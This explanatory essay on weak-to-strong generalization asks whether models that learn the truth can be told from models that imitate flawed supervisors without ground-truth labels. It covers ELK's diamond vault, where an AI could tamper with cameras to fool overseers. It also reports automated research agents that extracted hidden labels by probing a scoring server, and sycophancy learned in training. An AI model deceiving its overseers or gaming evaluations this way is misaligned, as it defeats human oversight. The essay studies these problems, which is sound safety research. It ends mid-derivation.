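# Can students that learned the truth be told from students that learned to imitate their supervisor, without ground-truth labels?

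## Two students trained on the same imperfect labels

In weak-to-strong training, a capable model (the *strong student*) learns a task from the answers of a less capable model or person (the *weak supervisor*). These answers, some of them wrong, are the *weak labels*. *Ground truth* means the correct answers, whether or not anyone has them.

AI safety researchers study this arrangement because it resembles a problem they expect people to face with AI systems more capable than humans. Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that strengthens whatever behavior human raters score highly. It depends on raters who can tell good behavior from bad. A rater given a million lines of complicated code may be unable to tell whether it does what the user asked or is safe to run, and the ratings will then contain mistakes.

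A student trained on such labels could learn the task itself and answer correctly even where the supervisor is wrong, which would make it a *truth-tracking student*. It could instead learn to predict what the supervisor would say, errors included. The alignment literature calls this *supervisor-imitating student* a "human simulator". Anyone who has the ground truth can tell the two students apart by marking their answers, but telling them apart is hard when nobody has it.

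### The experimental setup

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI gave the problem its standard experimental form in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had no superhuman models to test, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman student. Each experiment involves three models, all already trained on a large body of text (pretraining) and then trained further on one task (finetuning). The team first finetuned the small model on the correct answers for half of a dataset and recorded its predictions on the other half, which are called weak labels. They then finetuned the large model on the weak labels alone. Finally, they finetuned another copy of the large model on ground truth to estimate the ceiling, which is how well the student could do under a perfect supervisor.

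Their measure of success, *performance gap recovered* (PGR), places the student on a scale between the other two models:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Average accuracy was 79.2% for the supervisors, 82.5% for the students and 86.3% for the ceiling models. The students recovered 3.3 of a possible 7.1 points, a PGR of about 0.46.

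In the original experiments, PGR was almost always positive but varied widely. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR ranged from near zero with the smallest supervisors to above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Students recovered only about a tenth of the gap on ChatGPT's reward-modeling data, where the task is to predict which of two replies a person would prefer.

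Later methods have done much better. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for training methods, and the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a chat-preference dataset. Two human researchers who spent seven days tuning earlier methods on the same data reached 0.23. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and partly on coding (0.47), but it gave no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

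### Why a student may beat its supervisor

A model trained to reproduce flawed answers can end up with better ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that this happens because the student has already learned much of the task in pretraining, so the weak labels only need to point to it. Goel and colleagues examined this by sorting test questions according to whether the supervisor and the ceiling model had answered them correctly. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right, the students were right 71.9% of the time, which Goel and colleagues attribute to the students' prior knowledge. The students also got 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor had right and the ceiling model had wrong, so some knowledge seems to pass from the weak model to the strong one as well. This second figure may overstate the transfer, because two training runs of one model will differ by chance on questions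 it finds hard.

The number of weak labels matters too. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should produce a perfect imitator and a PGR of zero. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that language models larger than their teacher beat it only while the training data was limited, and ended up matching it as the data grew. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) derives a similar pattern mathematically for linear regression. Even a student with the same capacity as its teacher can improve on it, provided there are enough weak labels to supply the signal but not so many that the student also learns the teacher's noise. A student therefore has to fit the labels imperfectly to outperform its supervisor, so a close fit is a doubtful sign of quality.

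### Choosing among candidate students

A training run produces many candidate students, because the developer saves copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, at intervals. The developer can get more candidates by training again with a different *hyperparameter*, a setting such as the learning rate, or a different *random seed*, the number that fixes chance details such as the order of the training examples. Twenty checkpoints from each of ten seeds at five learning rates make a thousand models, and the developer has to pick one.

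The choice of when to stop training matters a good deal. In the reward-modeling experiments of Burns and colleagues, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had gone through the data once. Compared with training to the end, stopping when true accuracy peaked raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in those experiments and by 15 on the language benchmarks. The team calls this "cheating" because it uses the correct answers. Their legitimate method on the language benchmarks, stopping when the student best matched the weak labels on held-out questions, gave a PGR 10 points lower than cheating did.

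*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, the student reaches an early point in training where it fits every correctly labeled training example and no mislabeled ones. Because there are only two possible labels, the student then gives the true answer on every training example. In the paper's experiments, later checkpoints often fell to the supervisor's accuracy or below it. The same run can therefore produce a student that tracks the truth on its training data and, later, one that does no better than the supervisor.

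For each method, *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports the best test accuracy reached at any point in training and the test accuracy of the checkpoint that scored best on a noisy validation set. The difference is the accuracy a developer loses by using imperfect labels to choose the checkpoint.

### What a label-free criterion may use

A selection criterion scores every candidate, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A *label-free criterion* computes that score from the inputs (the questions), the weak labels and the students' outputs, which include the probability a student gives each answer and the answers of earlier checkpoints. Some criteria also read a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a question, which can be obtained without an answer key. A label-free criterion may not use the correct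 answer to any question, in any form.

A test that uses no ground-truth labels also can't use scores computed from them, even a single number for a whole test set, because those scores reveal information about the labels. Wen and colleagues kept the true labels on a remote server, which returned only a PGR score for each set of predictions. The agents found that they could work out a label by changing a single prediction, submitting again and seeing whether the score went up. They also trained models from many random seeds and kept the one that scored best on the server.

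In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from the supervisor's activations whether a weak label is right, then train students only on the labels it scores highest. In six of eight comparisons on multiple-choice knowledge tests, these students did at least as well as students trained on ground truth. The method needs no correct answers to the questions at hand, but it is not label-free, because the small network has to be trained on a related task with known answers, here a different benchmark.

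The match with held-out weak labels described above is one criterion that does qualify. In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) propose stopping when the model's predictions on its own training set fluctuate least, which they find tends to happen just before the model starts to fit the wrong labels too closely. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) compares supervisors for a given student using a score based on both models' internal representations, and this score correlates strongly with how well the student performs. The evidence for both criteria comes from comparison with true labels. A developer can apply them without true labels, but has to assume that a relationship measured on tasks with known answers also holds on the new task.

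### Three students and a thousand questions

Suppose a supervisor answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 800 right. Three candidate students, all trained on its labels, answer the same questions.

Student T is always right, so it agrees with the supervisor on the 800 questions the supervisor got right and disagrees on the other 200. Student S copies the supervisor on every question. Student R repeats all 200 of the supervisor's mistakes and disagrees with it on 200 questions where the supervisor was right.

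| Student | Answers that agree with the supervisor | Correct answers | PGR, if the ceiling model is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 800 | 1,000 | 1 |
| S | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |
| R | 800 | 600 | −1 |

Agreement with the weak labels ranks S first, because no student can agree with a supervisor more than a copy does. Choosing the student that agrees least doesn't work either, because T and R tie at 800, even though one is perfect and the other is worse than the supervisor.

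It would help surprisingly little to know how accurate the supervisor is. Say the developer learns that exactly 800 of its answers are right, but not which ones. Take any student that departs from the supervisor on 200 questions, and let *k* be the number of those on which the supervisor was wrong. Each of these *k* departures corrects an error, and each of the remaining 200 − *k* introduces one, so the student gets

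$$800 + k - (200 - k) = 600 + 2k$$

questions right. For T, *k* is 200; for R it is 0. The developer knows that S gets 800, and that either of the others gets somewhere between 600 and 1,000. Reading through the individual questions does not reveal *k* as long as the weak labels and the students' answers are all there is to read, since the developer would have seen exactly the same thing had R's answers been the true ones.

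Real students usually fall between these extremes. Burns and colleagues found that students trained in the plain way often agreed with their supervisors, frequently at a rate noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. In the example, a student that agreed on 900 questions would have to share at least 100 of the supervisor's errors, because the supervisor was right on only 800. This is a useful way to detect imitation, but it requires knowing the supervisor's accuracy, which is calculated from ground truth.

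### Who holds the answers

Researchers can fill in the column of correct answers because they work on tasks with known answers and hold some back. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, divided each dataset into four parts. The supervisor learned from ground truth on the first part and labeled the second for the student. The supervisor's predictions on the third part determined when to stop training the student. EleutherAI used ground truth again only on the fourth part, to grade all the models.

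An overseer of superhuman work has no ground-truth labels to test a student against. Some difficult work can be checked without them. On the coding task, Wen and colleagues' agents determined which programs were correct by writing and running tests, and needed neither the supervisor nor the student. But there is no such test for whether a model answers questions about its code honestly, and a person who cannot follow the code cannot grade the answers. EleutherAI concluded that even when a student happens to generalize as hoped, confirming it requires a signal more reliable than naive human supervision.

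Burns and colleagues raised the same problem as future work, asking whether one can reliably estimate generalization error (how often a model errs on new questions) without labels. They also suggested properties of the desired student that might be measurable without ground truth. It should be able to disagree with the supervisor where the supervisor is wrong, the concept it has learned should be natural or salient to the model, and its answers should be consistent. Student S lacks the first property entirely. Student R disagrees with the supervisor exactly as often as T does, so of these properties, only salience and consistency could distinguish R from T.

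## What it means to track the truth and to imitate the supervisor

A truth-tracking student and a supervisor-imitating student can be told apart only on the *disagreement region*, the inputs where the supervisor's answer differs from the correct one. In the example with 1,000 questions, this region is the 200 questions that the supervisor got wrong.

Student R repeats the supervisor's answers there, as the copying student S does, but R is not an imitator because it departs from the supervisor elsewhere. A full definition therefore has to cover every input, both inside and outside the disagreement region. A truth-tracking student matches the correct answers throughout, and a supervisor-imitating student matches the supervisor's. If a question has more than two possible answers, a student can also give an answer that matches neither the truth nor the supervisor.

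### Changing the fact and changing the opinion

Matching answers do not show what those answers depend on. A student could get every question on a test right by picking the longer answers, if those all happened to be correct. A stricter definition is based on how a student's answers would change if the circumstances did.

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, gave a definition of this kind for human knowledge, which he had first published in 1981. On his account, a person who believes a true statement knows it if two further conditions hold:

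- if the statement were false, the person would not believe it;
- if the statement were true, the person would believe it.

Nozick describes a belief that meets both conditions as one that tracks the truth. A driver who looks at a real barn in a region full of papier-mâché copies fails the condition about falsehood, because he would have believed he saw a barn even if it had been a copy. The condition about truth rules out some beliefs that are true by luck, so it isn't redundant even though the person already believes something true. In one of Nozick's examples, newspapers report a dictator's death and then falsely deny it. One person misses the denial and goes on believing the truth. Nozick is reluctant to call this knowledge, because that person would have believed the denial if they had seen it.

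Philosophers have argued for decades over whether such conditions define knowledge, as Becker and Black recount in *The resilience of sensitivity*. The conditions are still useful for telling the two kinds of student apart if we replace the person's belief with the student's answer. When only the fact or only the supervisor's opinion changes, the truth-tracking student's answer follows the fact and the imitator's follows the opinion.

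*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model trained on a human engineer's labels of whether programs are correct. Suppose one program contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. A programmer could fix the bug without changing how the program looks to the engineer, or leave the bug in and add harmless code that looks wrong.

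| Version of the program | Correct answer | Engineer's answer | Truth-tracking student | Supervisor-imitating student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle bug | broken | works | broken | works |
| Bug fixed | works | works | works | works |
| Subtle bug plus harmless code that looks wrong | broken | broken | broken | broken |

Fixing the bug changes only the truth-tracking student's answer, and adding the suspicious-looking code changes only the imitator's. The two students would look the same if tested on only one of the altered versions.

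The student has to be the same model in every situation being compared. *Fact-Tracking Belief and the Backward Clock* (2018) states Nozick's conditions for situations where the person forms beliefs by the same method. For a student, the method is the finished model, which receives new inputs but no further training. If the supervisor had held different opinions during training, the labels would have been different, and even a truth-tracking student might have learned something else.

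Some facts cannot change, however. Becker and Black report the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush's objection that a truth of logic holds in every possible world, so there is no situation in which to ask what someone would believe if it were false. The same is true of arithmetic. A test can get around this by changing the question instead of the fact. Suppose the supervisor thinks that 91 and 97 are both prime, although 91 is 7 × 13. Asked whether each number is prime, a truth-tracking student answers no for 91 and yes for 97, while an imitator answers yes for both.

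### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known illustration of the two students. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and mechanical devices. A predictor in the system takes the first part of a camera recording and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine.

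To correctly predict what the camera will show after such tampering, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output, the *reporter*, which can draw on these calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on situations simple enough that any tampering is obvious and they are confident of the answer. These people are the weak supervisor, and the reporter is the strong student.

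Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's account of the scene into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the direct translator looks for the diamond among those points and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". A *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. If the system tampers with the camera in a way that no person could spot, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still on the pedestal.

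Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so more questions of the same kind would not separate them. A question can separate them only if a person who saw the video would get it wrong, and that person would then mark the direct translator's answer as the mistake. Christiano and colleagues point out that if people make any such mistakes in the training data, the human simulator fits the data better. They see a need for some penalty on the human simulator even when the data is perfect.

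*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) explains that a "human simulator" works out answers for itself, much as a person would, instead of reading them off the predictor. It need not aim to please anyone, so the name can mislead. A reporter that reasons with somewhat different concepts could also fit all the training answers and then fail on questions too hard for people. The definitions above depend only on a student's answers, so a student that shares all its supervisor's blind spots counts as an imitator even if it contains no model of the supervisor.

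### Truthfulness and honesty

When the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe, its answer is false, and it also contradicts what the predictor has worked out. These two faults can occur separately. Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it states what is actually the case, and *honest* if it states what the model believes most likely. They represent a model's beliefs as probabilities. An answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest if, for every other possible answer *ŷ*,

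$$P_A(Y = y \mid x) \ge P_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid x)$$

where *x* is what the model observes and *P_A* is the probability according to the model's own picture of the world. An honest answer is therefore the model's best guess, even if the model is far from certain.

Their example of an honest mistake is a football referee who relies on linesmen to call offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time, a referee who repeats one of their rare wrong calls is honest but not truthful, and nobody with the same information could have done better. Another referee might have linesmen who are always right but be convinced that they have taken bribes, so he overrules them and disallows a good goal. He is honest too, but he misjudged information that was enough to make the right call. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable model whose observations settle the answer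 avoids both kinds of honest mistake and is truthful exactly when it is honest.

Testing for honesty and testing for truthfulness require different evidence. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with ground truth, so an inaccurate model can still be honest. Both measurements require a way to find out what the model believes. Without one, honesty has no operational definition, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Tracking the truth is a matter of truthfulness, which concerns how answers relate to facts and can be defined without any account of what models believe.

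### Hard cases

If the supervisor is never wrong on the available inputs, the disagreement region is empty, and the same answers both track the truth and imitate the supervisor. The two kinds of student can then differ only on inputs that nobody has tried yet. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. Suppose it learned from a supervisor who reads the same measurements, and that the instruments worked throughout its training. Then the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. If the supervisor trusts the gauge, an imitator answers "no wind". A truth-tracking student that knows about the fault estimates the wind from the other measurements.

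A claim that a student tracks the truth is therefore always a claim about some range of inputs. Nozick's conditions are similarly limited, since they cover the situations that would arise if the statement were false, not every conceivable one. If a supervisor could not be wrong on any input, the two kinds of student would not differ.

An imitator might also copy a better-informed version of its supervisor. To improve the vault's training data, Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, and an observer who happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing. A reporter that simulates this observer answers wrongly, but one that simulates an ideal observer, who checks all 100, answers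 correctly. It fails only when the vault's AI exploits something that no human understands, such as an unfamiliar physical effect in the camera's transistors. This student corrects the mistakes of its real supervisor that the ideal observer would catch, but it repeats the ideal observer's own mistakes.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to produce a student of this kind. They trained a model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The reward for accepting a wrong answer was higher when the evaluator was more suggestible, and each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. When they then described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, which the model had never seen in training, its accuracy averaged 73.8%, against 51.5% for a model trained on the same kind of rewards without the descriptions.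 But the method was unreliable and failed in three of the nine training runs.

A student may also imitate on one topic and track the truth on others. Suppose 180 of the supervisor's 200 mistakes concern arithmetic, and 20 concern whether a program is safe to run. A student that corrects the arithmetic and copies the other 20 mistakes gets 980 questions right. Its PGR is 0.9, yet it repeats every mistake the supervisor made about safety. Because a single score for the whole test can't show this, the definitions have to apply to each topic separately.

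Honest mistakes are easy to confuse with imitation, because on a yes/no question in the disagreement region, any wrong answer is also the supervisor's answer. Suppose a student passes the program with the subtle bug because of its own false belief about the programming language. It gives the same answer as the engineer, but adding the harmless code that alarms the engineer would change an imitator's answer and not this student's. On this question the student neither tracks the truth nor imitates the supervisor. Rewarding true answers would still encourage it to be honest. As Friedl and colleagues point out, a referee whose every call is checked by an infallible video review does best to call what he thinks most likely, even though he will sometimes be wrong.

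### Random slips and learnable errors

Whether weak labels favor imitation over truth depends on the kind of mistakes in them. Suppose an engineer judges every program correctly but presses the wrong button 20% of the time, at random. Each program, working or broken, still gets the correct label with a probability of 0.8, so a student that always predicts the engineer's most likely label is always correct. With random errors like these, predicting the supervisor's usual answer is the same as tracking the truth. A student can memorize the slips in its training examples, but it cannot predict them on new programs, because nothing about a program indicates whether the engineer will slip.

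Now suppose an engineer always presses the intended button but overlooks nine in ten bugs of one kind, in which two parts of a program change the same data at once. This is a *learnable error*, because a student can recognize a program with this bug and predict that the engineer will pass it. The most likely label for such a program is "works", but the correct answer is "broken". If 2% of programs have this bug and the engineer makes no other mistakes, 98.2% of the labels are correct, compared with 80% for the engineer who presses the wrong button. Yet a student learns to give wrong answers only from the more accurate engineer's labels.

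Friedl and colleagues define the boundary exactly. Let *x* be what the student observes, *Y* the correct answer and *E* the evaluator's answer. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, for some question,

$$\arg\max_y P(E = y \mid x) \ne \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid x)$$

Imitating the supervisor and tracking the truth lead to different answers only when the supervisor's most likely answer is not the one most likely to be correct. Predictable errors alone don't make them differ. If an engineer misjudges 30% of long programs and 5% of short ones, a student can predict where mistakes are more common, but the engineer's most likely label is still correct for both. When there are two possible answers and the input determines which is right, the supervisor has to be wrong more than half the time on some recognizable kind of question. With five possible answers, a supervisor who is right 40% of the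 time still gives the correct answer most often if each wrong answer gets 15%. If one popular misconception gets 45%, it becomes the best prediction of the supervisor's answer.

Friedl and colleagues prove that a student must reproduce the evaluator's learnable mistakes to agree with it as often as possible. Harris and colleagues give sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as an example in current models. Agreeing with the user is a simple rule that accounts for a lot of the feedback, so models readily learn it in training.

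Christiano and colleagues argue that if a training method favored the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it would also tolerate a few learnable errors. For instance, if 10,000 examples were enough to train the direct translator, the method could cope with an error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

Which errors are learnable also depends on the student. Li and Cai (2026) write in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say, especially if they learn from human data as current models do. The students in their experiments had no comparable practice predicting weaker models, so the results may understate how easily a superhuman model would copy human mistakes.

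## Why the same observations fit different truths

Without ground truth, a developer cannot tell student T, which corrects all 200 of its supervisor's mistakes, from student R, which adds 200 new ones, and another thousand questions of the same kind would not help. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if it has the same value in any two possible worlds that produce the same observations. Without further assumptions, a student's accuracy is not identifiable from anything a label-free criterion may use.

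### The argument step by step

1. A label-free criterion computes its score from the questions, the weak labels and the students' outputs, sometimes with their activations.
2. None of these contains a correct answer. All of them could stay exactly as they are if the correct answers were different and the supervisor's mistakes fell on different questions.
3. The same observations give the same scores, so the developer picks the same student in either case.
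4. Whatever answers a student gives, the observations fit a world in which those answers are the correct ones.

A "possible world" here is any set of correct answers that the observations do not rule out. The number 91 is not prime, but a developer who knows only that the supervisor called it prime cannot rule out that it is. Whichever student the developer picks, the observations fit one possible world in which that student is always right and another in which a rejected student is always right and the chosen one is not.

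The second step holds even though supervisors usually learn from the facts. A competent supervisor would have given different labels if the facts had been different, but the developer sees only the labels, and a supervisor with other strengths and weaknesses could have produced the same ones. Looking at activations does not help, since they depend only on the question and the student's weights. Adding random steps to the procedure does not help either, because Li and Cai prove that such a procedure gives the same results with the same probabilities in any two worlds that share their observations.

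The table shows how many of the 1,000 questions each student gets right in four worlds. S is the student that copies the supervisor.

| Student | T is always right | R is always right | S is always right | T is always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1,000 | 600 | 800 | 0 |
| S | 800 | 800 | 1,000 | 200 |
| R | 600 | 1,000 | 800 | 400 |

The developer observes the same thing in all four. Knowing that the supervisor is right on 800 questions would rule out only the last two.

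### Shifting and flipping the truth

When the answers are numbers, there is a simple recipe for constructing such worlds. Let *f* be the correct answer, *e* the supervisor's error and *g* the weak label. Li and Cai point out that for any amount *h*,

$$g = f + e = (f + h) + (e - h)$$

A supervisor's label is the truth plus the supervisor's error, so adding *h* to the truth and subtracting *h* from the error leaves every label unchanged. If a supervisor values a house at 310,000 dollars, the house may be worth 300,000 and the supervisor 10,000 too high, or it may be worth 320,000 and the supervisor 10,000 too low. Any particular student can be made right about every house if *h* is the student's answer minus the original truth for each house. The same shift works with several supervisors, because it changes all their errors equally and so doesn't change their disagreements.

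For yes/no questions, one can instead swap true and false. A student that was right on a fraction *a* of the questions is then right on 1 − *a* of them, so the ranking of the students reverses, as in the last column of the table, where R beats S and S beats T. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, works out what one can learn about test-takers without an answer key. The paper's equations treat all possible answers alike, so the observed responses alone give no reason to favor any of them.

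A developer can rule out the flipped world by assuming that the supervisor is right more than half the time. This assumption is often reasonable, but it is still an assumption about the facts, and it does not help separate T from R.

### Hidden error rates

The same difficulty arises in the statistics of noisy labels, even when mistakes are random. Suppose a supervisor labels 70% of a group of programs "works", and nothing else about the supervisor or the programs indicates how many really work. If the supervisor is never wrong, 70% of the programs work. If it gives the wrong label 10% of the time, 75% of them work, because 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%. If it gives the wrong label 30% of the time, they all work. A student that always answers "works" could therefore be right 70%, 75% or 100% of the time.

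*Integrated Weak Learning* (Hayes, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a general method for turning one combination of true answers and error rates into another that produces the same weak labels. It also shows that knowing the error rates would usually be enough to recover the true proportions. For a single annotator, *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that a continuous range of such combinations fits the same data. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) calls the model "fundamentally unidentifiable" without further assumptions about its structure.

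If the supervisor mislabels some questions more often than others, more data may not help a student learn the truth. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that for any learning method, there is a world in which its error stays above a floor proportional to the average rate of wrong labels. Fitting the noisy labels comes within a constant factor of this floor. Doing better requires some correct labels or strong assumptions about the data.

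### When known answers come from somewhere else

A developer might hope to measure accuracy on a task with known answers and apply the result to a new task. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) studies the limits of this approach. It assumes complete knowledge of the questions and correct answers in one setting (the *source*) and of the questions alone in another (the *target*), which is far more information than is available to a label-free criterion.

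Their first proposition concerns a *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into categories. If the classifier is unrestricted, its accuracy in the target setting is identifiable if and only if the assumptions and the data together determine the true probability of each answer for each input in that setting.

If the observations determine the true answers, a developer can use those answers to grade any classifier. If two versions of the truth are still possible, they differ on some inputs, and some classifier agrees with one version on all of those inputs. Its error then depends on which version is right, which the observations cannot settle. A label-free test that could grade every possible student would therefore also determine the true answers. Particular students can be easier to grade. For example, the copying student S has exactly its supervisor's accuracy, so a developer who knows the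 supervisor's accuracy can grade S without knowing any of the true answers.

Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of change between settings. They illustrate this with two common assumptions. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each answer for a given input stays the same. Under *label shift*, the mix of correct answers changes, but the mix of inputs with each answer stays the same.

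Suppose a classifier at a clinic diagnoses flu in every patient with a cough. In summer, 10% of patients have flu. 90% of patients with flu cough, and 10% of the others do, so the classifier is wrong about 10% of patients. In winter, half of the patients cough, and nobody has tested them for flu. There may be an outbreak in which flu causes a cough as often as before (label shift). Or the clinic may have run a campaign inviting people with coughs to come in, in which case a patient with a cough is no more likely to have flu than in summer (covariate shift).

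| Per 1,000 winter patients | Outbreak | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Cough and flu | 450 | 250 |
| Cough, no flu | 50 | 250 |
| Flu, no cough | 50 | 6 |
| Neither | 450 | 494 |
| Classifier's error rate | 10% | 26% |

The summer records and the winter coughs are identical in the two cases. Any method that gets the outbreak right gets the campaign wrong.

Garg and colleagues' version uses a numerical measurement instead of the cough. They state that every classifier has different error rates under the two assumptions, but they missed some exceptions because of a sign error in their proof. If the two groups are equally common in the source setting, a classifier that divides them at the midpoint has the same error rate under both assumptions. Their conclusion still holds, because it needs only one classifier whose error rates differ.

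### Two worlds that call for opposite decisions

Li and Cai construct a small example in which the missing information reverses what the developer should do. They ask whether training a student on a supervisor's labels gives better answers than using the supervisor directly. The *gain* is the supervisor's mean squared error minus the student's, so a positive gain means the student is better.

Each question consists of three independent coin flips, *u*, *z* and *v*, each equal to +1 or −1. Two supervisors answer as follows:

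$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v$$

The student can use *u* and *z*, but has no way to represent *v*. Training gives it the closest function it can represent, which mathematicians call a projection. Here that simply means dropping the *v* term:

$$s_1 = 2u + z, \qquad s_2 = -2u + z$$

The correct answer is one of two functions:

$$f_+ = \tfrac{1}{2}u + v, \qquad f_- = -\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$$

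Because the flips are independent and average zero, the mean square of *au* + *bz* + *cv* is *a*² + *b*² + *c*². If the truth is *f*₊, the first supervisor's error is 1.5*u* + *z*, with a mean square of 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. The student's error is 1.5*u* + *z* − *v*, with a mean square of 4.25, so the gain is −1. If the truth is *f*₋, the same calculation gives 11.25 for the supervisor and 8.25 for the student, a gain of 3.

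| | Truth is *f*₊ | Truth is *f*₋ |
|---|---|---|
| Error of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of the student trained on it | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |
| Error of supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of the student trained on it | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Gain | 3 | −1 |

The student always discards the *v* term. With the first supervisor, this removes something correct in one world and a mistake in the other.

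The developer could also train on a weighted average of the two sets of labels, giving weight *t* to the first supervisor and 1 − *t* to the second. The student then learns (4*t* − 2)*u* + *z*, and its mean squared error is

$$\left(4t - \tfrac{5}{2}\right)^2 + 2 \;\text{ if the truth is } f_+, \qquad \left(4t - \tfrac{3}{2}\right)^2 + 2 \;\text{ if it is } f_-$$

The best weights are (5/8, 3/8) in the first case and (3/8, 5/8) in the second. Using either pair in the other case raises the error from 2 to 3.

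No procedure without true labels can reliably avoid these mistakes, however much unlabeled data it has and however many students it trains. Suppose that, with probability *p*, it outputs that the first supervisor's gain is positive. Since the observations are the same in both worlds, so is *p*. The procedure is wrong with probability *p* if the truth is *f*₊ and 1 − *p* if it is *f*₋. One of these is at least one half, so in one of the worlds the procedure does no better than a coin toss. For similar reasons, any choice of weights has an expected excess error of at least 1/4 in one of the worlds. Equal weights, which ignore the data, have an excess error of exactly 1/4 in both.

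The gains are opposite only because the student cannot represent *v*. If the truth were *u*/2 or −*u*/2, which the student can represent, training on either supervisor would give a gain of 1 in both worlds, although the best weights would still differ.

Li and Cai also give an example in which the developer knows much more about the supervisors. Each supervisor fits the truth as well as it can with the one feature it can use, and the developer knows its exact error, which is the same in both worlds. Yet training on the first supervisor lowers the error by 1/6 in one world and raises it by 5/2 in the other.

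An assumption about the truth narrows the range of possible gains. In the original example, suppose the truth contains *v* with some coefficient *c*. Only this coefficient matters to the first supervisor's gain, which is

$$(1 - c)^2 - c^2 = 1 - 2c$$

If *c* lies between −1 and 1, the gain is between −1 and 3. The two worlds reach both ends of this range, so the limits are *sharp*, meaning that no narrower ones would be correct. If *c* lies between −0.4 and 0.4, the gain is between 0.2 and 1.8, so training on the first supervisor is sure to help. Li and Cai prove a general version of these limits and stress that the supervisors' disagreements cannot establish the restriction on the truth, which has to come from outside.

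### What the observations do settle

Some conclusions hold in every world that fits the observations. When two students disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share *d* of all questions and are both wrong on a share *a*, their error rates add up to *d* + 2*a*, which is at least *d*. T and R disagree on 400 of the 1,000 questions, so at least one of them is wrong on 20% or more. If two students always agree, this lower bound is zero, and they could both be right every time or both be wrong every time.

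Corrada-Emmanuel uses this asymmetry to design alarms that need no answer key. If a developer requires every student to be at least 85% accurate, the disagreement between T and R shows that one falls short, but not which one. Counting how often a single student gives each answer also rules out some results. Suppose a student answers "a" four times and "b" six times on a ten-question test. There are 286 possible combinations of how many questions have "a" as the correct answer, how many of those the student gets right, and how many of the "b" questions it gets right. Only 35 are consistent with the student's answers, but they still include every score from zero to ten.

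More follows if the developer knows the supervisor's error rate *e*. Let *m* be the share of yes/no questions on which the student departs from the supervisor, and *k* the share on which such a departure corrects a mistake. Each correction removes a mistake and every other departure adds one, so the student's error rate is

$$e + m - 2k$$

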